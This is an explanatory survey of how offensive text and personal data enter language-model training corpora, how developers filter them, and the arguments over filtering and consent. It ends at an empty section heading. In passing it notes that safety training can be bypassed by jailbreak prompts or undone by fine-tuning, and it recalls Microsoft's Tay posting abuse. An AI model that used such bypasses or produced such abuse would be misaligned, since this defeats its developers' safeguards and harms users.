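# Offensive content in language model training data: where it comes from, how it is filtered, and who consents

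## Where training text comes from and what counts as offensive

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word (a "token"). It learns to do this from examples, mostly text that people wrote for other purposes, such as encyclopedia articles, novels, product pages, forum arguments and, increasingly, messages to chatbots. Some of that text is abusive, obscene or criminal, and some reveals private facts about real people. Developers disagree about whether to delete such material before training, keep it or rewrite it. There is a separate dispute over whether anyone should have asked the people who wrote the text for permission first.

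Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model works through a huge collection of text, called a corpus, while a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It will finish a recipe if given the opening, and it may well do the same with a racist rant. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, train it to prefer better answers over worse ones, and reward it for getting things right, so that it answers questions helpfully and declines some requests.

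The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI has published their data for each of these stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material, and that building it used over 90% of the total computing. Offensive text can enter at any stage, but most of the text enters while the base model is being built.

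### Four kinds of source

Selected works, such as books, encyclopedias, research papers and legal texts, are the oldest kind of training text. Someone chose each source, and usually an editor or publisher had already chosen the text in it. Early models could be trained on these works alone. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists the training data of BERT, a 2018 model, as 76% Wikipedia and 24% books. Modern models need more text than such works can supply. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%, and academic PDFs make up 13.6%.

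Crawled web pages fill most of the gap. Programs collect them by following links and saving what they find. The most widely used archive belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 and that publishes a new crawl about once a month. Its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. Common Crawl text makes up 76.1% of Olmo 3's mix, and it supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed the organisation's staff, who were keen to correct the idea that they hold a copy of the internet. The archive covers only part of the web and is not a representative sample of it. Some of the largest companies, including Meta and OpenAI, run their own crawlers.

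The third kind is public user-generated text, which people post on forums, social media and comment pages. Developers sometimes collect it separately. According to Longpre and colleagues, forum posts, social media and other conversation made up half of the training data for PaLM, a 2022 Google model. Every web crawl also picks up some of this text, even when developers don't seek it out.

Private user inputs are what people type or upload to a chatbot. This text is unpublished, and its writers meant it only for a machine to read. A company that runs a chatbot can train on these conversations directly. An early case went badly in 2016, when Twitter users taught Microsoft's bot Tay to post abuse. Conversations can also affect what goes into a corpus without being included themselves. Ettinger and colleagues built a filter that scores the quality of web pages, and their examples of good text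 included WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

### "Curated" and "raw" are ends of a scale

The common division of training text into curated and non-curated sources works only at the extremes, such as an encyclopedia and an unprocessed crawl full of menus, duplicates and spam. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021), for instance, contrasts curated encyclopedias and books with non-curated content from the web. But hardly anyone trains on an unprocessed crawl. The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion crawled documents, had 9.7 billion left after cleaning and removing duplicates, and then selected from those.

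Nearly every real corpus falls in between. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model whose corpus is small, openly licensed and "fully curated", although 73% of it is general web text, most of it from a selected part of a larger web corpus. The Pile, a popular collection from 2020, includes the text of pages whose links had at least three upvotes on Reddit, so the forum's users in effect curated that part of the collection.

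The clearest evidence comes from Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, who took a cleaned crawl of 200 billion tokens and used a classifier to label each page by format. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of the corpus and personal blogs 22.9%. User reviews and question-and-answer sites added another 2.7%. So about a third of a corpus that had already been through cleaning was ordinary people writing as themselves. (The labels are a small model's imitation of a larger one's, and the two agreed on about 92% of the clear cases, so the exact shares are soft.)

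Stricter filtering does not reliably change this. Wettig and colleagues applied two popular quality filters to the same crawl. One, which favours educational pages, cut the share of comments and forums from 8.3% to 4.4%. The other, which favours pages similar to a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations and some Reddit answers, raised it to 12.4%. "Curated" therefore means only that somebody selected or filtered the text by stated rules, and whether the result contains forum quarrels depends on those rules.

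### The material at issue

Most working definitions of offensive content come from moderation systems, which companies built to control what users post and how models respond. People who filter training text have largely borrowed these definitions, along with the word "toxic". Longpre and colleagues use it for text that a classifier flags as profane, explicit, insulting or threatening, and they warn that a human reader might disagree with the classifier.

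*Lost in Localization* (2025), which presents a multilingual safety test called RabakBench, distinguishes hate speech from insults by whether it targets a protected trait such as ethnicity or religion. Telling someone their singing is terrible is an insult, while a derogatory remark about an ethnic group is hate speech. A call to burn the group's temple is a more serious level of hate speech.

OpenAI's moderation categories, which *ProGuard* (2025) reprints, cover sexual material meant to arouse but exempt sex education. Sexual content that includes a person under 18 has its own category.

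Definitions of violence differ. OpenAI's covers content that promotes or glorifies violence, or that celebrates suffering. The chipmaker Nvidia's Aegis guidelines, as *Jagged Judges* (2026) adapts them, cover any mention of physical force to cause harm but exempt neutral depictions in context. A history of trench warfare should pass under both definitions, but under Nvidia's it passes only if whoever applies the rule also applies the exemption.

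Illegal material includes guides to fraud and advertisements for drug markets. Much of it is politely worded, so a test for rudeness will miss it.

Private information, such as a bank statement, is a separate problem because it can do harm without offending anybody. Ettinger and colleagues faced this problem when they cleaned their academic PDFs. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, so deleting every document with those details would have removed much of the collection. They instead asked whether each document was of a type meant for the public, and removed 4.9% of the PDFs they checked.

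### Hateful text and text about hate

Whether text counts as offensive also depends on context. Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to online abuse. In one of its examples, a post calls feminism a divisive force in society, and a reply repeats the phrase almost word for word to argue against it. Journalists, teachers, courts and testifying victims also repeat hateful words.

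*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) classifies whole web pages as safe, "topical" (discussing a harmful subject) or "toxic" (promoting the harm). An encyclopedia article on the history of riots is topical, and a page that promotes racial hatred is toxic. The hardest pages for the paper's tools were news-style reports that relay one party's hateful statements about another without endorsing them. Errors on these pages are discouraging because such reports are among the pages most worth keeping.

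### One slur in four texts

Suppose a racial slur appears in four documents. The first is a comment thread under a news story, where one commenter uses it to insult another. The second is a novel in which a bigoted character says it. The third is a court judgment in a discrimination case, which quotes what a supervisor called the claimant. The fourth is a chatbot conversation in which a user writes, "My manager called me this in front of the whole shift at the warehouse. Can I complain?"

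A word list, or blocklist, either removes all four documents or keeps them all, depending on whether it includes the slur. The original version of C4, a cleaned crawl that Google released in 2019, dropped every document containing any word on a public list of obscenities. Under that rule, one line of dialogue containing a listed word is enough to remove the novel. Word lists also miss hateful text that contains no slurs. Luccioni and Viviano found that their word list picked up racial slurs, while a classifier also caught debates about racial supremacy.

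A classifier would do better, though unevenly. Perspective, a widely used classifier from the Google unit Jigsaw, gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Its developers trained it on comments from online forums, so it is good at detecting insults like the commenter's. The novel's score would depend on how the text is split. When Mendu and colleagues ran Perspective on long pages, they split each page into pieces of 500 characters and kept the highest score. With that method, a single ugly exchange can give a whole book a high score. For the judgment, the nearest evidence is Gligorić and colleagues' test on replies that oppose hate, which is only a rough guide because those replies are a different kind of text. Perspective wrongly flagged 20% of the replies (±7.5 points) and missed 37% of the hateful statements.

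The chatbot message fits the available categories worst. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examines 174 category definitions from 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks. Of the 144 clear enough to code, 104 describe model output and 25 describe user intent. None covers a user reporting harm that someone else did to them. The paper is concerned with children who disclose abuse, but the same gap affects the warehouse worker. A classifier would probably detect a slur and an angry tone but have no label for a request for help.

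A human reader would tell the four apart at once, and would also notice that the last one concerns an identifiable manager at an identifiable workplace and that its author never meant it for publication. Blanking out the slur would not fix either problem. But nobody can read billions of documents, and even careful readers disagree. Mendu and colleagues had two specialists, each with more than five years' experience, label 491 pages. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is good agreement, but the specialists still had to talk through a fair number of pages, and the novel might well have been one of them.

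### Provenance and consent

Much of what the human reader knows about those four documents is their provenance, meaning where each text came from, who wrote it, and on what terms someone collected it. A published novel has most of this on its title page, but a forum comment may have only a username, which can be lost when a crawler reduces the page to plain text. The makers of Manacá-1B store every piece of their corpus with its source, language and quality score, which is more than most developers disclose. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases and found that only three adequately described the mix of domains in their pretraining data. They also point out that naming Common Crawl as a source does not show which of its pages a developer used.

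Consent is a person's agreement to a particular use of their words or data. An opt-in rule requires a developer to get that agreement before using the data, while an opt-out rule lets the developer use it unless the person objects. Common Crawl's crawler follows robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should not access, and the organisation publishes the legal opt-out requests that publishers send it. Both arrangements give a say to whoever runs the site, but a person who posts a comment there has no control over the file. A warehouse manager likewise has no control over what an employee types into a chatbot about the manager's conduct.

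Disputes over filtering depend on factual questions whose answers people often assume rather than check. These include how much offensive text each kind of source contains, whether removing it makes the finished model produce less abuse, whether a model trained on few slurs can still recognise them, and whose writing is removed along with the abuse. For conversations with chatbots, the questions also include what happened when developers let bots learn from their users, what people agree to when they start typing, whether the law requires more than that, and whether anyone outside the company could tell from the records if it had kept its promises.

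## How offensive text is found and removed

Developers remove offensive text in stages, usually starting with those that need the least computing. A program can check a page's address against a list without opening the page, but judging meaning requires a model that processes every word. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German model for phones, orders its filters to save computing. The simple stages cost very little even for a web crawl. Ettinger and colleagues spent about $11,300 on the rule-based filtering that cut Olmo 3's crawl to 38.7 billion documents, or about four and a half cents per million documents in the original crawl.

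Filters also differ in how much text they delete at a time. Some remove a whole website, others a document or a single sentence, and this choice can greatly change how much damage the same test does.

### Sources and addresses

Developers first choose which sources to collect, and early developers often did no further filtering. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) gives the example of BERT, whose developers ran no further checks on the encyclopedia articles and books they had chosen. Selection applies to whole sites or collections, and the main resource it requires is people's time. For the multilingual model BLOOM, the organisers held hackathons where language researchers listed websites worth crawling. The typical error is leaving out a community or subject because nobody thought to list it.

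A developer who crawls the open web usually starts with an address blocklist, which drops every page from a listed site. According to *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025), the list for RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon models, held 4.6 million addresses of spam and adult pages, and the list for the Chinese model InternLM2 held 13 million domains. Meta and some others also block sites likely to hold a lot of personal information. Looking up an address takes almost no computation, but blocklists don't remove much. For Olmo 3, the blocklist removed 0.9% of documents.

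Blocklists remove some harmless text and miss some offensive text. If a forum is on the list, all its harmless threads are removed too, while abuse in the comments under a newspaper article stays because nobody would list the newspaper. Blocklists also miss new sites until someone adds them.

Some developers therefore search the address for suspicious words. *FLUX* (2026), which documents a recent web-filtering pipeline, uses three lists. A word on the "strict" list counts only if it stands alone between separators such as hyphens. A word on the "hard" list counts anywhere in the address, and words on the "soft" list count only if two of them appear. The separators matter because "sex" on the hard list would block any address containing "essex". On 10,000 archive files from a 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, the three lists removed 3,284 documents and less than 0.1% of the tokens. Deleting the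 web addresses inside the remaining pages removed 1.13% of the tokens.

### Word lists

The next filter searches the page's text for forbidden words. The best-studied case is C4, which excludes any document containing a listed word, as the previous section described. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, by Dodge, Sap and colleagues, points out that the list began as a way to keep obscene suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete box. The list contains slurs, but also "porn" and "sex".

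Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus with and without the rule. It has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the rule, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The rule therefore removed under 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. These figures imply that the average removed document was about 1,400 tokens long and the average surviving one about 430. A rule that removes whole documents would be expected to remove longer ones more often, because every further paragraph is another chance for a listed word to appear.

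To find out what the removed documents were about, Dodge and colleagues took a random 100,000 of them and used a program to sort them into 50 topic groups. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. The list was therefore a poor detector even of pornography, though the remaining 69% weren't necessarily harmless, since the program sorted by subject and a political page can be hateful. Dodge and colleagues advised developers not to use blocklists on crawled text.

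Word lists also miss a great deal. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that 0.01% of C4's documents were toxic according to a word list and 5.75% according to a classifier. Some of the gap is hateful text that contains no hateful words, but some comes from how the documents were selected and counted. The word-list figure is low partly because C4 had already been filtered with a similar list. The classifier figure counts a document as toxic if any one of its sentences is flagged, so the chance of a false positive grows with the document's length. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sentences, independently each time, a harmless document of 50 sentences would have a 40% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40).

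### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from text that people have labelled as toxic or not, and the developer removes text that scores above a chosen threshold. The standard tool has been Perspective, which Jigsaw offers for free. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found 29 that used it to filter training text.

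Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the service's last day. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and won't help users move to another tool.

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its instructions to labellers were looser and let a comment count as toxic if it was either rude or likely to make people leave. A score of 0.7 from Jigsaw's model expresses the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, assuming that half of all comments are, which is far from true of any ordinary corpus. It does not mean that 70% of readers would object, or that the comment is 70% as bad as the worst one.

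The service scored only the first 501 characters of any text it received, a limit missing from its published documentation. Anyone who sent a whole web page got a score for roughly its opening paragraph. Splitting pages first, as Mendu and colleagues did, avoids this problem but requires many more requests and lets errors accumulate as described above.

Perspective was free and responded in about a tenth of a second, but a web crawl is too big for it. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. At that rate, one request for each document in Olmo 3's original crawl would have taken more than 16 months, even with no other traffic.

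Perspective's errors follow from scoring short pieces of text without their context. It raises false alarms on replies that oppose hate and tends to miss hate that depends on background knowledge. It is also uneven across languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model, and it did so without version numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing models, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Two developers who both report "Perspective, threshold 0.7" may therefore have used quite different filters.

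Many developers instead train a classifier, very often on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that Jigsaw published with human labels. *Dolma* (2024), the open corpus behind the first OLMo models, used these comments to train two classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" text. Both run on fastText, a small open-source program that turns each word into a list of numbers, averages the lists and draws a simple boundary between the two classes. This is fast enough to classify billions of pages on ordinary processors. But averaging loses most of the information about how the words fit together, so such a classifier probably struggles to distinguish using a slur from quoting it.

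The Dolma classifiers act on sentences, so a false alarm removes one sentence and leaves the rest of the page. This loses less text than C4's rule, but it can leave a gap in the middle of an argument.

Larger networks can learn from the same comments. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes one trained on 320,000 Jigsaw examples to imitate Perspective. On 50,000 Common Crawl documents, its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective's. This is high agreement, as the paper says, but the two sets of scores share only about 64% of their variation, so they will often disagree about documents near a threshold. InternLM2's developers trained one filter on Jigsaw comments and another on a pornography dataset that Perspective had labelled. Filters like these will continue to reproduce Perspective's judgments of toxicity after the service ends.

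The available replacements have problems too. Detoxify, the most popular open one, was also trained on Jigsaw's data. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it without changing its name. Llama Guard and similar models take a definition of harm from the prompt, which allows for more context but leaves the definition to whoever writes the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues found no classifier with both fixed versions and clear documentation of what it measures and where the measurement stops being valid.

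Developers can also train classifiers on different labels. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, describes a separate classifier for each of nine languages, trained mainly on data labelled for violence and for bias over race, gender, religion and ability. The developers removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. Some developers instead rewrite high-scoring passages, or tag them as toxic and train on them.

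### What moving the threshold does

Even a fairly good classifier removes mostly harmless text when offensive text is rare. Suppose 20,000 documents in a corpus of one million (2%) are hateful. The classifier catches 80% of the hateful documents (its hit rate) and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The filter then removes 16,000 hateful documents and 49,000 harmless ones. About three quarters of the removed documents are harmless, and 4,000 hateful documents remain in the corpus.

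The reason is that harmless documents outnumber hateful ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group outweighs a high hit rate on the small one. If *p* is the hateful share of the corpus, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the harmless share of the removed text is

(1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *ph*].

Raising the threshold means removing only documents with very high scores, which lowers both rates. Lowering it raises both.

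| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hateful documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Harmless share of removals | Hateful documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.5% | 10,000 | 4,900 | 33% | 10,000 (1.0% of what remains) |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 16,000 | 49,000 | 75% | 4,000 (0.4%) |
| Low | 95% | 25% | 19,000 | 245,000 | 93% | 1,000 (0.1%) |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low removes another 3,000 hateful documents and another 196,000 harmless ones, or about 65 harmless documents for each hateful one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a hateful document does in training and how badly the developer needs the text, neither of which the classifier measures.

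These rates are invented, but the volumes of text removed are realistic. *Dolma* reports a trial of two thresholds on real crawled text. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the text, close to the 6.5% in the middle row. A threshold of 0.0004, meant to catch anything even slightly toxic, removed 29.1–34.9%, somewhat more than the bottom row. Test models generally performed better with the low threshold, but the developers chose the high one because they needed to keep the corpus large. They planned to start with more crawled text next time and filter it more strictly.

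The rule in *Apertus* removes 5% of the documents in each language and sets the threshold to match. If 2% of the documents in some language were hateful, even a perfect classifier would have to remove three harmless documents for every two hateful ones. If 8% were hateful, at least three eighths of the hateful documents would stay. Removing the same percentage everywhere is easy to explain, but it is stricter in some languages than in others.

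The calculation also shows why test results can mislead. On a test set that is half hateful and half harmless, only 6% of the text the middle-row classifier flags would be harmless. With the same classifier and threshold, 75% of the flagged text in the crawl would be harmless. Perspective's scores are based on the assumption of such an even split.

### Quality filters

A quality filter may affect more offensive text than any toxicity classifier does, even though it does not test for offence. For GPT-3's filter, the best-known early example, OpenAI's researchers trained a classifier to recognise text similar to a sample of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They then removed crawled documents that were too different from that sample. Dodge and colleagues note that this filter and the removal of duplicates cut GPT-3's Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes.

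Later filters are similarly severe. The web pages used to train OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, came from a crawl that had already been cleaned with rules and deduplicated. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the developers then removed the 90% of documents that a fastText quality classifier ranked lowest. Apertus removes far less for toxicity, at 5%.

The classifier acts on documents and takes little compute to run. Its typical error is treating style as a measure of worth, so it may pass a polished racist essay and reject a kind but badly spelled forum post. Its effect on offensive text is hard to predict, since the two popular quality filters compared earlier changed the share of comments and forums in opposite directions.

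The most detailed recent account is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) from Reflection, a company that publishes its models' weights. The team started with 245 billion raw web pages, had 97 billion left after removing exact copies, and sorted them by subject. A standard set of rules for clean web prose would have removed 80–88% of the technical text they ended up keeping, so they wrote separate rules for each subject. A large language model then graded several hundred thousand documents, and the team trained a small classifier on the grades. This method has become common because running a large model on every page would be far too expensive. Among English pages, rules removed 68.3% of the tokens left after the team deleted near-duplicates, and the classifier removed 55% of the rest.

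Reflection also tested quality classifiers on a small set of difficult pages, including well-written documents on taboo subjects. Each score is the probability that a classifier ranks a good page above a bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. FineWeb-Edu, a popular filter for educational text, scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. DCLM, also widely used, scored 0.65, and Reflection's own classifier scored 0.91. Reflection's classifier had an advantage because the company picked the pages and set the standard of quality.

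### Personal information

Names, phone numbers and bank details need a different kind of filter, which usually deletes or replaces a few characters and leaves the rest of the document alone. The usual tool is a regular expression, a pattern that describes the form of a string, such as some characters, an @ sign and a domain name for an email address. Dolma's developers used regular expressions, accepting some loss of accuracy, because model-based detectors would have been too slow for three trillion tokens. Deleting the strings instead of replacing them with a placeholder made no difference to the performance of their test models, as one would expect when so little text is affected.

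Patterns produce false alarms whenever ordinary text happens to have the right form. *mOSCAR* (2024), which describes a multilingual corpus, reports that in a set of matches checked, two might have been genuine API keys (the secret codes programs use to log in to online services) and most of the rest was noise. Patterns also miss information that has no fixed form, such as "the only dentist in the village", which can identify someone as surely as a phone number.

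A language model can deal with such cases, though running one costs much more. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), which describes a Korean model, reports that simple masking often makes sentences less fluent and overlooks information that depends on context. The model's developers used one step to find sentences with personal information and a second to rewrite them with generic substitutes. They report that this cut the remaining personal information from 89.28% to 0.13%. The starting figure is far too high for ordinary web text, so it presumably refers to passages already flagged as risky.

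Ettinger and colleagues' method for PDFs avoids the problem of relying on patterns by judging the document as a whole, but it can miss a home address in a public document. It is hard to tell how common these methods are among developers. *From Data to Device* notes that few projects report anonymising their training data at all.

### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier conducted the broadest survey of filtering practice. They collected 55 technical reports on English-language models, mostly from six public leaderboards, searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "hate", and sorted what they found into eight strategies.

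| Strategy | What developers do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on established collections | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | Pick web pages by an outside signal, such as Reddit votes | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | Drop pages unlike a reference set | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop text that a classifier scores as harmful | OLMo, Qwen |
| Rule-based | Apply word lists or other fixed rules | T5, Falcon |
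| URL blacklist | Drop pages from listed sites | Falcon |
| Human-in-the-loop | Have people choose sites or label examples | BLOOM, LaMDA |
| Safety policy | Filter by the developer's own policy | Gemini, EXAONE 3.5 |

The last row does not describe a specific technique. Google's report on Gemini, for example, mentions safety filtering based on the company's policies without specifying whether the filter was a word list, a classifier or something else. The survey lists ten other models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, whose reports mention no filtering of harmful text.

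Stranisci and Hardmeier see a decline in openness. In their account, the first developers mostly ignored the problem. A second generation published its filters and data, a change they credit to a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender and colleagues. Most recent developers describe their filtering in general terms and release neither the scripts nor the results. Gemma's report, for instance, mentions only heuristics and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content.

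Parts of this history are questionable. C4 is their example of the second generation, but Google had released it before the 2021 critique. Dodge and colleagues provided the convenient copies with and without the word list, because rebuilding the corpus from Google's scripts cost thousands of dollars. The survey's verdict on GPT-4 also looks too harsh, since *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* describes a word list and in-house classifiers that OpenAI used against erotic text in GPT-4's training data. Some of the decline may also come from the sample, because older leaderboards ranked mostly research models while newer ones rank commercial products. Still, the 2025 survey covers a partly different set of models and reaches the same conclusion about disclosure. Most of the developers it examined, including those of Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron-4, did not disclose their filtering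 rules.

Reports from 2025 and 2026 show that the techniques have changed less than one might expect. *From Data to Device*, a report by German developers, still uses the UT1 blocklist, a public list of web addresses sorted by category, along with rules against profanity. Reflection's team also recorded each page's UT1 category and counted its blocked words, but used these as two signals among dozens. A program then tried combinations of signals and ranked the combinations by how much each raised the average quality of the remaining text per token removed, and people reviewed the top-ranked ones. Under this method, a count of obscene words can become grounds for removal if it helps to predict poor quality, which is different from judging whether the page is offensive.

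Projects now vary widely in how much they disclose about filtering. *Apertus* gives the training data, design and threshold of its toxicity classifiers, so an outsider could build much the same filter. *FLUX* reports how many documents each address rule removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* is just as exact about quality and duplicates, giving the loss at each step to a tenth of a percent, but it covers harmful text in a single paragraph. That paragraph states that automated filters removed sexual material and scrubbed sensitive personal information, and that future filtering will target individual kinds of harm. It does not name the detector, the threshold or the amount removed.

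## The main views on offensive text and on users' data

Most large developers filter some of their text and also correct the model afterwards. Reflection's team did both for Beam. After filtering the corpus, they trained one copy of the base model for ability and another on the principles it should follow. The *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that they then trained a final model to imitate both. Few people defend filtering alone or correction alone, but there is disagreement about how much each can achieve and about the drawbacks of filtering. People also disagree about permission to use text, whether the text is polite or abusive.

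Five positions cover most of the debate. Some people want developers to filter out offensive text before training, some want them to keep it and correct the model, and some want the people affected to share in the decision. On permission, some hold that developers must ask before using people's words, and others that they may use them by default as long as anyone can object.

### Clean the text before training

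Supporters of cleaning argue that developers should keep a model from learning to produce abusive text, because later training can't reliably remove the ability. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) hold in *Safety Pretraining* that a base model that has learned from abusive text keeps the ability to produce more of it, and that post-training only teaches the model to hold back. They summarise this as "alignment is not unlearning", where alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. The restraint can fail when someone words a request to get around it (a "jailbreak"). It can also wear off when someone trains the model a little further ("fine-tunes" it) for an unrelated purpose, such as solving maths problems.

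This argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen what users ask and what the model answers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that once a company has published the weights, it can't recall them, and other people can alter their copies however they like. Rathi and Radford extend the argument in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) to hosted models, where developers keep adding defences and attackers keep finding easy ways past them.

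Deleting a page also deletes whatever else was on it, so some supporters prefer rewriting. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful pages to explain the harm. A web page showing a lynching postcard became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynchings were. The worst pages became requests that an assistant politely refuses. A model trained on the results should still learn that lynchings and the Holocaust happened, but from text that treats them as crimes.

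Maini and colleagues compare this with raising children, who learn about violence and injustice gradually, from adults who explain them. The comparison supports rewriting much better than deletion, because good history teachers teach their students about massacres. It also suggests starting with harmless material and introducing difficult subjects later, but the *Safety Pretraining* models received the rewritten material from the start. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested the order directly. Introducing the rewritten material after some delay often helped, and the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe in ordinary use. Leading advocates of cleaning now reject its simplest form, and their position is closer to the opposing one than the slogan suggests.

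Developers also have a commercial reason to rewrite text instead of discarding it. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites forecasts that developers will run out of new public text within about a decade. People write far more than crawlers can reach, but much of it contains private facts or abuse. The paper's method prompts a language model to make the smallest change that lets each text pass a test, such as containing no private facts. A filter would discard a long, useful email because it mentions a bank account, whereas rewriting could keep nearly all of it. In the worst case, rewriting takes about a third as much computing as training a model on the same text, though developers can reuse the cleaned text for later models.

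Much of the recent support for cleaning training data concerns weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic experimented with removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI mentions filtering out harmful content, especially about biosecurity. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big laboratories could easily afford such filtering but are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do it.

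Filtering could work against weapons knowledge and still fail against abuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the two differ in kind, a guess they offer to reconcile conflicting experiments. A laboratory technique is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that was never trained on them is unlikely to reproduce it. An insult requires no precise knowledge, and a model can put one together from ordinary words. If they are right, a developer could sensibly remove weapons manuals from the training data but keep hostile forum arguments.

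### Keep it and correct the model

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, agree that post-training bypasses unwanted abilities without erasing them, but they take this as a reason to strengthen a model's knowledge of toxicity, so that it can better detect toxicity in its own output. They observe that people often offend by accident because they don't know the many ways words can hurt. A model trained without abusive text might do the same.

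Li and colleagues also propose an explanation for why some abusive text in training could make a model easier to correct. Inside a model, a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in a space of numbers, and a developer can make the output less toxic by shifting the model's internal numbers in the opposite direction. But a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts overlap, and one that is rare in the training text is likely to overlap heavily with common ones. If, after strict filtering, a model's direction for toxicity lay close to its direction for slang, suppressing toxicity would also damage its handling of slang. With more examples of abuse in training, the two directions should separate, and the developer could suppress toxicity without much harm to slang. Li and colleagues tested this by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious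 for abuse, to a clean corpus. The results supported their explanation up to a certain amount of abuse, beyond which adding more made the models harder to correct.

The argument depends on judging the finished model. Most people use models only after post-training, so it matters little that a base model produces offensive text if correction works better on it. Meta took a similar approach with an earlier family of models, and *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report, gives several reasons for leaving toxic text in the corpus. Developers might want to adapt the model to detect hate speech, which is easier if the training data included some. Filtering might also accidentally remove text about particular demographic groups. Meta's researchers also observed that models pretrained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer examples of safe behaviour in post-training.

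According to the report, Llama 2's base models did not beat their rivals on toxicity tests, and the developers suspected that light filtering was the reason. They advised anyone deploying a base model to add further safety measures. But Meta had released the weights, so it couldn't make people follow that advice. Supporters of cleaning the data worry about this situation.

Another argument for keeping text concerns model performance. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue that with enough computing power the best filter is no filter, because large models can learn something useful even from very poor text. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that hand-designed methods tend to lose to simple ones that make better use of growing computing power. If the finding holds at the largest scales, filtering will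 increasingly limit models' performance, whatever its effect on safety. However, the experiments measured how well models predict good text and answer test questions, not how often they produce abuse, so a developer could accept every result and still remove hate speech for other reasons.

The claim that a model must know something to avoid it is also false as a general rule. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the filtered models still learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones did. They describe this as surprising because earlier work on toxic text had suggested the opposite. The claim therefore has to be defended for abuse specifically. A model may still need to see abuse to recognise it in other people's writing, even if it doesn't need to see abuse to avoid producing it.

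### Share the decision with the people affected

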